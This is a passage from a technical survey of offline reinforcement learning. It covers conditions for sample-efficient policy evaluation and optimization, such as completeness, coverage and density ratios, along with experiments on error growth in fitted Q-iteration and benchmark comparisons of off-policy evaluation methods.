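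Bootstrapping is safe with functions that are constant on groups because averaging within a group can't increase the largest error, so each Bellman step shrinks that error by a factor of γ. If Q⋆ is constant on the groups, it is the only function that the step leaves unchanged. Q⋆ therefore scores close to zero against every partner, and the step noticeably changes any bad candidate paired with Q⋆.

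The grouping can merge states with very different futures. The merged model may then reach states that the target policy rarely visits and the data barely cover, even if ordinary concentrability holds in the original environment. Jia and colleagues proved that the difficulty of evaluation depends on coverage in the merged model. The pushforward condition still holds after merging, because if every probability of transitioning to s′ is at most C_S·μ(s′), any average of those probabilities is too.

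The price is the number of records, which is of order

C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸),

where C is C_S·C_A and ε is a fraction of the largest possible return. With C = 10, a logarithm of 20, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 2 × 10²³. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of |F|. For choosing among ten trained Q-functions, a hundred comparisons are enough, and Xie and Jiang recommend the method for that purpose.

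The condition suits environments where each action spreads probability over many next states, such as the hidden locations with endless images that Chen and Jiang described. It excludes most deterministic environments, because each successor has probability 1. μ must therefore give each successor at least 1/C_S, so at most C_S different states can ever follow an action. An analyst can check the part about actions if the logging probabilities are known, but checking the part about states requires transition probabilities for states that may appear only once in the log.

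### A second class for density ratios

Another way to avoid completeness is to measure Bellman errors without squaring them. Write w for the density ratio d^π/μ. Weighting each record by w turns an average over the data into an average over the target policy's visits:

E_μ[ w(s,a)·( q(s,a) − r − q(s′,π(s′)) ) ] = E_π[ b(s,a) ].

The right-hand side, summed over steps, is exactly the error in the estimated return. Because nothing is squared, the effects of random next states average out and cause no bias. At the clinic's second visit, for example, w is about 2.9 for well patients who received treatment, 0.9 for unwell patients who received it, and 0 for everyone else.

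Since w is unknown, *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses a second function class to model it. The method picks the q that minimizes the largest weighted average over all candidate weights. The true Q^π gives zero for every weight function, so the minimum is near zero. If the second class contains the true w, the selected q therefore gives nearly the right return. The number of records needed is polynomial in the horizon, the coverage constant and the logarithms of both class sizes, and the data need to cover only the target policy.

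A small class that contains the ratio would reveal the hidden groups of states in examples like the one by Liu and colleagues.

Finding the best policy requires further conditions, because the policy and its density ratio are both unknown. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) assumes a gap in value between the best action and the others, while Zhan and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the data. With this penalty, the value class must contain a function that does not satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, and it is hard to judge whether a given class contains that function.

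A candidate ratio can at least be tested. The weighted visits at one step determine the weighted visits at the next, so for any test function f, the average of w·f(s′,π(s′)) at step h must equal the average of w·f(s,a) at step h + 1. A candidate that violates this on held-out data is wrong, but one that passes for a few test functions may still have errors that those functions don't detect.

### Deterministic transitions

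If each state and action has only one possible next state, the squared gap on the data exceeds the squared Bellman error only by the noise in the reward. That noise is the same for every candidate, so minimizing the squared gap over F also minimizes the squared Bellman error. Realizability is enough because Q^π has zero Bellman error. Under concentrability, the number of records needed is of the same order as for a complete class.

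*Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) treats deterministic dynamics separately because single recorded transitions are then enough to estimate its training loss. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√N for all candidate value functions at once.

Deterministic transitions do not remove the need for coverage. Both the main example of Wang and colleagues and the two-state example of Amortila and colleagues have them. When transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state, full coverage is also a very strong requirement. Every reachable state-action pair then has some policy that visits it with certainty, so its share of the data must be at least 1/C, and there can be at most C such pairs at each step. With so few pairs, a table would suffice and function approximation would be unnecessary. Combining determinism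 with full coverage is therefore useful mainly when episodes start in many different states, or when only one policy has to be evaluated.

Engineers often know whether a simulator or a game is deterministic. They can also look for repeated states in logs and compare what followed. Slight randomness does little harm, since the bias it introduces equals the variance of the next state's estimated value. Assuming determinism is unrealistic for patients or customers.

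### Whole episodes and linear values for every policy

Foster and colleagues proved that full coverage and linear Q-functions for every policy are not enough for statistically efficient learning if the data consist of separate transitions. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) showed that these conditions are enough for policy optimization if the data consist of complete episodes. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan later extended the result to policy evaluation.

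A small example shows how completeness can fail in this setting. In state s₁, going up gives a reward of 1 and no reward after that, while going down gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to s₃, which has value 0.5. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so they can share the feature value 1. If the current estimate for s₃ is 0.7, one Bellman step gives 1 for up and 1.2 for down. No linear function can fit both, because it must give the same value to actions that share a feature.

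The difficulty comes from states where the choice of action hardly affects the return. Removing these states by treating all their actions alike leaves a linear MDP, which is Bellman complete. To skip them, the learner builds each regression target by summing the recorded rewards until the episode reaches a state where the choice matters, then adding the current value estimate at that state. This requires consecutive records from the same episode, so separate transitions are not enough. Skipping states where the choice changes the return by less than α reduces accuracy by at most Hα, but a smaller α requires larger weights in the linear class.

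The learner doesn't know which states to skip, but about Hd² numbers are enough to describe a skipping rule. Among all such rules, it keeps those under which the data determine the Q-estimates tightly. For optimization, it then selects the estimate with the highest value at the start, because no policy can be worth more than the best one. For evaluation, a high value doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, so the learner looks for a rule under which skipping makes almost no difference to the target policy's estimated value on the recorded states. The behavior policy chooses the actions in skipped states, so the learner has to know that policy's action probabilities.

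With C₀ for the full-coverage constant and rewards between 0 and 1, the numbers of trajectories are of order

- C₀³H⁷d³/ε² for optimization, down from C₀⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² in the 2024 paper
- C₀⁵H⁷d³/ε² for evaluation.

With C₀ = 5, ten steps, ten features and a tolerance of 1 on returns between 0 and 10, the bounds are about 1.3 trillion trajectories for optimization and 31 trillion for evaluation, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At one trajectory per patient, a hospital with 100,000 patients a year would need about 300 million years to collect the larger number. These are upper bounds, so the methods might do well with far less data, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

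Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan also did not know of an efficient way to compute either method. Zheng's 2026 algorithm solves that problem for optimization. The evaluation result applies in principle to websites that randomize, since they often log their action probabilities, but doctors don't log theirs. Nobody can check from a log that the Q-functions of all policies, including those no one has ever followed, are linear.

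### What is settled

The table lists the main results as of late 2026. "Possible" means a polynomial number of samples is enough, regardless of the number of states.

| Task | Data | Function class | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Separate transitions | Linear, contains Q^π for every policy | Features only | Impossible, exponential in H (Wang and colleagues) |
| Both | Separate transitions | Linear, contains Q^π for every policy | Full | Impossible, grows with the number of states (Foster and colleagues) |
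| Evaluation | Trajectories | Contains the target's Q^π | Target policy | Impossible, exponential in H (Jia and colleagues) |
| Optimization | Trajectories | Contains Q⋆, complete under T | Best policy | Impossible in general (Liu and colleagues) |
| Both | Separate transitions | Complete | Full | Possible (Chen and Jiang) |
| Optimization | Separate transitions | Linear, complete under T | One good policy | Possible (Golowich and Moitra) |
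| Optimization | Separate transitions | Contains Q^π for every policy considered, complete under each T^π | One good policy | Possible (Xie and colleagues) |
| Optimization | Separate transitions | Contains Q⋆ | Pushforward | Possible (Xie and Jiang) |
| Optimization | Separate transitions | Contains value and density ratio of the best penalized policy | That policy | Possible (Zhan and colleagues) |
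| Optimization | Trajectories | Linear, contains Q^π for every policy | Full | Possible (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári) |
| Evaluation | Trajectories, known behavior policy | Linear, contains Q^π for every policy | Full | Possible (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan) |

In a similar table, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan list two cases with trajectories and full coverage as impossible, but both are less clear than the table suggests. The first is optimization with only Q⋆ in the class. They cite Liu and colleagues, but the data in that proof covers only the best policy and leaves out the actions x and y. The second is a general, nonlinear class that contains every policy's Q-function. They cite a result by Foster and colleagues that uses separate transitions, and the 2024 paper notes that this result does not apply to trajectories.

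### A little interaction

Many of the hard examples become easy once the learner can collect even a few records itself. One episode is enough in the 50-state example of Wang and colleagues, because every episode starts in a sum state, where the reward gives the answer. One episode is also enough in the four-function example of Liu and colleagues, because it shows which final state action u leads to.

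More general results depend on how the learner can access the environment. A learner that can run its current policy can use observed returns as regression targets, which stops errors from multiplying. With resets, episodes can begin from a distribution that covers the important states. Several simple policy-improvement methods are provably efficient with such resets, but these usually require a simulator.

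*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines a log with new episodes that begin at the ordinary starting state. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, runs fitted Q-iteration on the log and all new data so far, uses the resulting greedy policy to collect one more transition for each step, and repeats. The log has to remain a fixed, substantial share of the training data. Otherwise the growing online data would outweigh it, and the estimate could become inaccurate again on states that only the log covers.

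Hy-Q needs no explicit pessimism. Its loss relative to a covered policy is at most the sum of two Bellman errors, one on that policy's states and one on the states its own greedy policy visits. Training on the logged data keeps the first error small. If the second is also small, the greedy policy is already good. If it is large, the greedy policy is visiting states where the value estimates have errors that the earlier data did not reveal, and training on the new records corrects them. In the three-state example of Zhan and colleagues, a visit to state C shows which action is rewarded there.

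The guarantee assumes that the class contains Q⋆ and is complete under T, that the log covers a good policy, and that Bellman errors have a low-dimensional structure of rank d. Hy-Q then comes within ε of the best policy after a total of order

C²V²H³d log(|F|/δ)/ε²

samples, offline and online together, where V is the largest possible return and C a coverage coefficient for the best policy. With C² = 5, d = 10 and otherwise the numbers used for a complete class, this is about 100 million.

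Song and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards that random play almost never finds. They used logs of 100,000 transitions from an expert, mixed in some runs with random play. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for exploring this game. CQL, which had only the log, failed completely with all three mixtures. Imitating the logged actions worked reasonably well with up to 20% random data and failed at 50%.

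Hy-Q runs its intermediate policies in the real environment, and the theorem limits only their total loss, which may grow with the square root of the number of rounds. A game can be restarted after a mistake, but in a hospital that loss would mean worse care for patients.

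## Controlled experiments on error growth

The proofs show that errors in fitted Q-iteration can multiply at every step, but they use environments built for that purpose. Whether errors also multiply in ordinary tasks depends on the features and the data, so it has to be measured. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) reported the first direct test. Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade worked on both this paper and the 2020 lower bound.

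### Good features and a million relevant records

Wang and colleagues used six simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection. In CartPole and MountainCar the agent picks from a few actions, and in Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d it moves the joints of a simulated body. For each task, they first trained a neural network with an ordinary online method. They used the final policy as the target policy and the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features. The network's value estimate is a linear function of these features, so realizability should hold approximately.

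They then recorded one million steps of the target policy. Every dataset contained these steps, plus either half a million, one million or two million steps of random behavior, or one million steps from one of four weaker policies. They ran fitted Q-iteration and LSTD on each dataset and compared the estimates with the true values at 100 randomly chosen states. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

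These are the root-mean-square errors of LSTD:

| Dataset | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| With 0.5 million random steps | 9.38 | 32.73 |
| With 1 million random steps | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| With 2 million random steps | 16.86 | 67.78 |

Adding twice as much random data raised the error from 0.7% to 5% of the average true value in Hopper (about 321), and from 4% to 20% in Walker2d (about 337). In a one-step problem with a correct linear class, the extra records would have improved the estimates.

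Fitted Q-iteration did much worse. When data from a weaker policy was added, its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and policy, and in some of those it grew exponentially from round to round. One of the nine was in CartPole, where no policy can be worth more than 100 because the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The other three CartPole errors were between 6 and 16, and the one above 1,000 did not come from adding the weakest policy's data.

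Wang and colleagues also tested whether fitted Q-iteration could at least distinguish the target policy from the weaker one. They counted a failure whenever the error exceeded the difference in true value, which happened in 19 of 24 cases. All four HalfCheetah comparisons succeeded, as did one in MountainCar. The count of 19 is more useful for judging whether anyone could have used the estimates to choose a policy than for judging how often errors exploded, for which nine is the better count. In one CartPole failure, the error was 6.58 and the difference in value only 4.18, on values of about 90, which is an ordinary inaccuracy. In two Hopper cases, the supposedly weaker policy was slightly better than the target, so the comparison could not succeed.

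### The matrix behind the growth

For discounted problems, Wang and colleagues derived a counterpart of the finite-horizon error formula. A single matrix takes the place of the separate ones for each level. With the features of all N records in the rows of Φ and the next ones in Φ̄ as before, it is

L = Λ̂⁻¹ΦᵀΦ̄/N, where Λ̂ = ΦᵀΦ/N + λI,

and after T rounds that start from weights θ₀, the error is

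θ_T − θ⋆ = Σₜ (γL)ᵗ u + (γL)ᵀ(θ₀ − θ⋆), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

In the last term, the superscript T is the number of rounds. The vector u is the error that noise and the regularization λ add in each round. The matrix L is an estimate of Σ⁻¹Σ′, the matrix in Perdomo and colleagues' condition. If γL has an eigenvalue of 1.05, an error along the corresponding eigenvector grows about 130-fold in 100 rounds.

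Wang and colleagues illustrated the formula with a simulation that had 100 features and a discount factor of 0.99. They drew the present and next feature vectors of every record independently from a normal distribution, and set the rewards so that a linear Q-function fit exactly, with no noise. The error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds with either 100 or 200 records, though much more slowly with 200. The powers of L grew at almost the same rate as the error.

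The simulation confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about distribution shift, because its errors grow from having too few records per feature. Present and next features are independent, so the true Σ′ is zero and L shrinks as records accumulate. By a standard result on random matrices, the largest eigenvalue of L is about √(d/(N−d)) for N records and d features. With the simulation's 100 features, that is 1 at 200 records and 1/3 at 1,000, where the error would quickly vanish. The CartPole and MountainCar experiments also used 100 features but had more than a million records, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the error growth there.

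### Why relevant records were not enough

At least 30% of every dataset came from the target policy, which keeps the concentrability constant for that policy to about 3. With complete features, fitted Q-iteration would have needed only a modest amount of data. Wang and colleagues conclude that features from a trained network can represent the correct value function and still be far from complete.

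The added records do harm through their regression targets. A random step in Walker2d often ends in a state that the target policy would never reach, such as a body about to fall over. The regression target for that step depends on the value of the target policy's action in that state. The log contains almost no such state-action pairs, so the linear function has to extrapolate. The extrapolation error then affects the weights that all records share, including the target policy's records. Concentrability for the target policy doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the states that the target policy visits.

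The result also held when Wang and colleagues switched to random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs. After they tuned these features to work well on the target policy's data, adding data from random behavior still made the estimates worse.

The experiments freeze the features and train only a linear output, whereas most practitioners train the whole network. Jiang and Xie cite the experiments as evidence that deep reinforcement learning commonly diverges, but a test of frozen features can't support so broad a claim. The experiments also cover only two algorithms. The choice of λ, however, favored those algorithms. Wang and colleagues tried five values and reported results for the one with the lowest true error. An analyst with only logged data can't choose λ this way, and the choice made a large difference once the data included random behavior.

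The most important limitation of these experiments is that a large share of the data came from the target policy. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked well on all these datasets. Someone who knew which records came from the target policy could have averaged its returns. The experiments therefore show a standard algorithm failing on data that included the target policy's own returns. Like Baird's example, they are evidence about algorithms and don't show that any real dataset is hard in the information-theoretic sense of the lower bounds.

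*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) applies the same idea as a remedy. It weights each record in the regression by its density ratio, so that each state counts in proportion to how often the target policy visits it, as in the convergence result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. In the Walker2d test, the correct weights would be close to zero for most of the random steps. These weights have to be estimated in practice, and according to the paper's analysis, errors in them matter to the extent that the function class can't represent Bellman updates.

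### Features trained to be complete

If incomplete features are the problem, one can try to train complete ones. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, look for features φ, a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

Mφ(s,a) ≈ γ E[ φ(s′,π(s′)) ] and ρ·φ(s,a) ≈ R(s,a).

When the reward and the expected next features are both exactly linear in the current features φ, one Bellman step turns the linear function w·φ into (ρ + Mᵀw)·φ, which is also linear. Features that barely vary are easy to predict, so the training objective also includes the log-determinant of the feature covariance matrix to encourage features that vary in every direction.

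Chang and colleagues tested the method, BCRL, on four simulated robots controlled from camera images. The log held 100,000 steps from a policy about a quarter as good as the target. They compared BCRL with CURL and SPR, two feature-learning methods that borrow from self-supervised computer vision. On some tasks, the error with CURL and SPR features grew exponentially with the number of regression rounds, while the error with BCRL features stayed stable.

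Chang and colleagues then added 100,000 steps from the target policy, so that no state-action pair was more than twice as common under the target policy as in the data. Estimates using CURL and SPR features still diverged. Poor coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, but incompleteness may not be the only other cause. Neither method trains its features to predict rewards or values, so the features may also fail to satisfy realizability. In another test, estimates on one task got worse when Chang and colleagues kept only the term for spread. The same doubt applies there, because dropping the other terms also removes reward prediction.

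Fitted Q-iteration with the whole network trained at once estimated the return from the starting states about as well as BCRL. BCRL did better only when the comparison included states from throughout the target policy's episodes. Training the whole network avoided the explosions in error on these four tasks without any special features, which suggests that frozen features caused part of the error growth in the earlier tests.

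BCRL is also hard to tune, according to Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*. Their own method, KROPE, starts from a measure of similarity between two state-action pairs x and y:

k(x,y) = 1 − |r(x) − r(y)|/(r_max − r_min) + γ E[ k(x′,y′) ],

where x′ and y′ are the next pairs under the target policy. Two pairs are similar if they give similar rewards now and lead to similar pairs later. KROPE trains features whose inner products match k.

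Pavse and colleagues prove that features with exactly these inner products are Bellman complete and keep fitted Q-iteration stable. Because the first part of k is positive semidefinite, the expected next features are a linear function of the current ones, stretched by at most 1/√γ. After discounting, each round therefore multiplies an error by at most √γ, or about 0.995 at γ = 0.99. A trained network matches k only approximately. In experiments comparing it with seven other methods, KROPE improved stability and accuracy on 10 of 13 offline datasets.

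A similar problem appears in *Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025), which treats policy evaluation as instrumental variable regression, a problem from econometrics. The regression target changes every round, so features learned without regard to the target may suit one round but not the next. Such features did poorly on a CartPole task, probably for this reason.

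### Learning from another agent's experience

Evaluating a fixed policy isolates error growth in the value estimates. In policy optimization, the learner also acts on its estimates, so small errors can harm its performance even if they don't grow. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, an active agent played and learned as usual, while a passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

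The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

To see whether bootstrapping was responsible, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's regression targets. The overestimates disappeared, but most of the gap in game scores remained. In a stricter test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on games the original went on to play. The copy started with the same weights, so the data came from its own initial policy, yet its play collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed just as badly when they replaced bootstrapping with regression on the observed returns.

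A chain of regressions can't explain a failure that also occurs with a single regression. The explanation is closer to the example by Rashidinejad and colleagues, in which one action is rarely tried. An agent that nearly always takes the action it rates highest produces few records of the others. The network sometimes overestimates those other actions, and a player that follows its estimates soon reaches screens that aren't in the data. Consistent with this, passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. They also improved when 10–20% of their training data came from their own play, and at 50% the gap between passive and active agents disappeared.

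When the passive agent borrowed all of the active agent's layers except the last and trained only a linear output, it played as well as the active agent, which seems to contradict the experiments with frozen features. But its data came from the same agent as its features, with no unrelated data mixed in. An agent can also play well with inaccurate estimates, as long as the best action gets the highest one, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the size of the error.

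*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to agents that learn a model of the environment. It uses DreamerV3, which learns to predict what will happen next and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Across 31 robotics and game tasks, offline agents performed worse than the online agents whose data they used. In a simple maze, the typical place on the online agent's route appeared 650 times in the data. The typical place on an offline agent's route appeared about 55 times if the agent sampled freely from the full log, and 37 times if it saw the same batches in the same order as the online agent.

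In some runs, Chen and colleagues gave the offline agents a model equivalent to the online agent's throughout training. The offline agents' performance still suffered, to varying degrees, so model errors are only part of the cause. Expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance, but adding exploratory data helped. Adding new interaction data equal to 6% of the offline dataset restored performance to the online agent's level. The averages come from three runs per task, so small differences between tasks are unreliable.

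### Predicting divergence in neural networks

A neural network's features change during training, so one can't compute a single matrix L in advance. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) instead use the neural tangent kernel G(x,y), which measures how much a training step that changes the network's output at x also changes its output at y.

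Suppose a training step raises the estimate for a record by 1, and this raises the estimate for the next state and action by 1.2. At γ = 0.99 the regression target has then risen by almost 1.19, so the estimate is further from its target than before. The next step raises both again. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. For a whole dataset X, with X⋆ for the next states and the actions the policy prefers there, they compute the largest eigenvalue of

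γG(X⋆,X) − G(X,X).

Training diverges if this number is positive. For the two-state process of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, it is proportional to 3γ − 2.5, so it is positive exactly when γ is above 5/6. Fitted Q-iteration diverges above the same threshold.

In experiments on D4RL, a benchmark of logged simulator data, the eigenvalue turned positive in the runs that diverged. The theory also predicts that, with plain gradient descent and a two-layer network, the reciprocal of the error falls linearly and reaches zero at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network's values became undefined at that step. With Adam, the optimizer most people use, a three-layer network's estimates grew with the cube of the number of steps. Divergence in training therefore need not be exponential. The steps here are updates to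 the network, whereas the lower bounds count steps of an episode.

The analysis assumes that the policy's preferred actions eventually stop changing. This happened in the experiments, but Yue and colleagues could not explain why. The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that many practical methods use to compute targets.

The problem comes from how ordinary networks extrapolate. They become linear far from the data, so a small change in the value estimate at a recorded action can cause a change several times larger at an extreme one. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread, keeps such changes local. Yue and colleagues tested it on random fractions of D4RL's locomotion data. With 1% of the transitions, it raised the total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300 for CQL and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which adds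 an imitation term to a standard method. Without normalization, value estimates diverged in every algorithm tested, including the conservative ones.

With the full data, normalization made little difference, and the best methods scored over 90 per task. A total of 300 is only about a third of what those methods scored across all tasks, so stable training doesn't make up for the missing data.

Divergence still occurs in applied work. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) found that a neural version of fitted Q-iteration was unstable and greatly overestimated values on logs from a game-playing social robot. CQL's estimates were closest to the average logged return of −1.36, but this doesn't prove that they were accurate, because a learned policy may have a different return from the policy that produced the logs.

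### Newer work on normalization and loss functions

Batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics computed over a batch of records, did badly in Yue and colleagues' tests. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced similar failures on Atari to the choice between normalizing with the current batch's statistics and with running averages from earlier batches. In C51, which predicts a distribution of returns, batch normalization outperformed both layer normalization and no normalization when the regression targets were computed using the current batch's statistics. Training stayed stable when the ratio of updates to new data was as high as 12. These agents learned online, so the result still needs to be tested on fixed datasets.

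Another approach replaces regression with classification. *Start Classifying* (2026), which applies it to training language models, describes the usual method. This method divides the range of possible values into bins and turns each target into a bell-shaped probability distribution over nearby bins. The network learns to predict these probabilities, and its value estimate is the average of the bin centers, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The estimate always stays within the chosen range, so it can't diverge as the networks in Yue's experiments did, but it can still be wrong by as much as the width of the range.

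Cross-entropy losses, which are used in classification, may help even when training doesn't diverge. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove that a small mean absolute error controls a policy's loss better than a small mean squared error, and that cross-entropy losses are better suited than squared loss to achieving a small mean absolute error. In their experiments with linear functions, algorithms with cross-entropy losses could outperform those with squared loss. Since the functions are linear, the advantage can't come only from the way deep networks train.

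*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the squared loss but normalizes the values. The method subtracts the batch's mean estimate from both the estimates and their targets, then divides both by the average distance from that mean. The mean cancels in the difference between estimate and target, so the loss is the ordinary squared error divided by the square of that distance. This prevents large values from producing large updates. For fixed targets, though, the best-fitting function is unchanged, so a full regression in each round would still multiply errors by the same matrix L.

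## Benchmark results and the effect of long horizons

Benchmarks compare many methods on tasks, logs and scoring rules fixed in advance, whereas controlled experiments isolate one cause of failure at a time. Most benchmarks for offline learning use simulators, where researchers can run any policy for a thousand episodes and measure its true return. These measurements show how large a method's errors are on a particular log. Theorems rarely give this information, because a lower bound only shows that some environment is hard, and many upper bounds are far too large to predict the actual error.

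Benchmarks do not test most of the theory's conditions. Nobody knows whether a neural network's function class is complete on a simulated robot, or how large the concentrability constant is. A method may fail because of incompleteness, limited data coverage or poor optimization, and it may succeed only because the data make the task easy.

### Estimating and ranking policies

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark named DOPE. Each task has one or more logs and 10 to 96 target policies of varying quality, whose true returns were measured over at least 1,000 simulated episodes each. DOPE scores methods on absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the policies in the right order and near 0 when its order is random. Regret is the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate, and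 it ranges from 0 if that policy is the best to 1 if it is the worst.

The tasks come from two older collections, RL Unplugged and D4RL. The RL Unplugged logs record the training runs of online agents, including their failures. The target policies were trained offline on those same logs, so the data and target policies overlap well. The D4RL logs come from sources such as random play, human demonstrations and single trained agents, while most target policies were trained separately online.

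One of the methods in DOPE is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which is fitted Q-iteration with a fixed target policy. The doubly robust method corrects an FQE estimate with importance weights, and DICE estimates density ratios. The autoregressive model learns to predict the next state, and the target policy then acts in the learned model. These are medians over tasks:

| Method | Rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, D4RL | Regret, D4RL |
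|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| FQE | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DICE | −0.11 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With good overlap, FQE clearly beats importance sampling. On RL Unplugged, where returns stay below about 180, the median error is 28 for FQE, 44 for importance sampling and 10 for the autoregressive model. On D4RL, no method clearly wins. A single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the differences between FQE, the doubly robust method and importance sampling are weak evidence about which is better. Importance sampling has lower median regret than FQE, but mean regret over all 39 logs is 0.30 for importance sampling and 0.29 for FQE. Picking at random among policies with evenly spaced returns would give a mean regret of 0.5.

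Importance sampling had some of its best results on long and difficult tasks, even though it should suffer most on long episodes. Its rank correlation was 0.91 for a running humanoid, where FQE had −0.02 with a squared loss and 0.74 when it predicted a distribution of returns. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, only importance sampling had correlations consistently above zero. DOPE uses a version that divides by the sum of the weights, so on long episodes the estimate comes mostly from the few logged episodes that most resemble the target policy's behavior. Such an estimate is a poor measure of a policy's return but may be enough to tell good policies from bad ones.

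DOPE also puts importance sampling at a disadvantage. It does not provide the behavior policy's action probabilities, so importance sampling has to use estimates, and a deterministic target policy almost never matches a logged continuous action exactly. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses target policies with four levels of random noise in their actions. Importance sampling and the doubly robust method were more accurate in that study than in DOPE. Its setting is realistic for websites that log their action probabilities.

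A method can rank policies well while estimating their values badly. On HalfCheetah with expert data, FQE's average error was 1,031, not far below importance sampling's 1,404, but its rank correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.01 for importance sampling. According to *DT²* (2026), which uses FQE to compare candidate policies, biases tend to cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another. This happens only if the biases are similar for both policies. In some of DOPE's tasks, FQE severely overestimated poor policies, and its rank correlation was negative on all three Hopper logs for which one was reported.

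In a simulator of sepsis treatment, *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) found similar total errors for importance sampling with normalized weights (0.291) and FQE (0.323). The importance sampling estimates varied widely from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.272. FQE's standard deviation was only 0.018, but its estimates were too low by 0.322 on average, so their stability was not a sign of accuracy.

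FQE remains a standard choice, and *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) describes it as strong on continuous-action benchmarks. Learned models may do better, as *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) names one, the energy-based transition model, as the best method on DOPE, well ahead of earlier ones. Results also depend on which settings a benchmark covers. Voloshin, Le and colleagues designed varied stress tests for *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but Fu and colleagues point out that all of them have discrete actions and logs that include every action the target policy might take.

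### More data on long tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether offline methods can solve hard tasks if they get enough data. They generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four simulated robot tasks. In one task a humanoid walks through a giant maze. In two others a robot arm presses 20 or 24 buttons to solve a Lights Out puzzle, and in the last an arm arranges eight cubes. The logged episodes last 1,000 or 4,000 steps and come from scripted controllers that pursued random goals without knowing the test goals.

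Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images and dropped test goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. They also checked that standard methods succeed on data from the same scripts when there are only two cubes or 16 buttons.

The most informative comparison changes only the regression target. SAC+BC, a standard method with a penalty for departing from the logged actions, uses one recorded reward plus its own estimate at the next state. The n-step version uses n recorded rewards before the estimate:

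y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, π(sₙ)).

Here n is 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. An estimate 1,000 steps from the goal then depends on 40 or 20 successive regressions instead of 1,000. The success rates on the 20-button puzzle, in percent, were:

| Method | 1 million transitions | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| n-step SAC+BC | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
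| SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

Increasing the dataset from a million transitions to a billion barely improved SAC+BC, which still solved one of the five test goals most of the time and never solved the other four. On the humanoid maze, with 100 million transitions, n-step targets raised its success rate from 36% to 91%. Park and colleagues also tried nine other changes, including longer training, larger batches and networks of up to 591 million parameters. Some helped on individual tasks, but none worked as well overall as shortening the chain of regressions.

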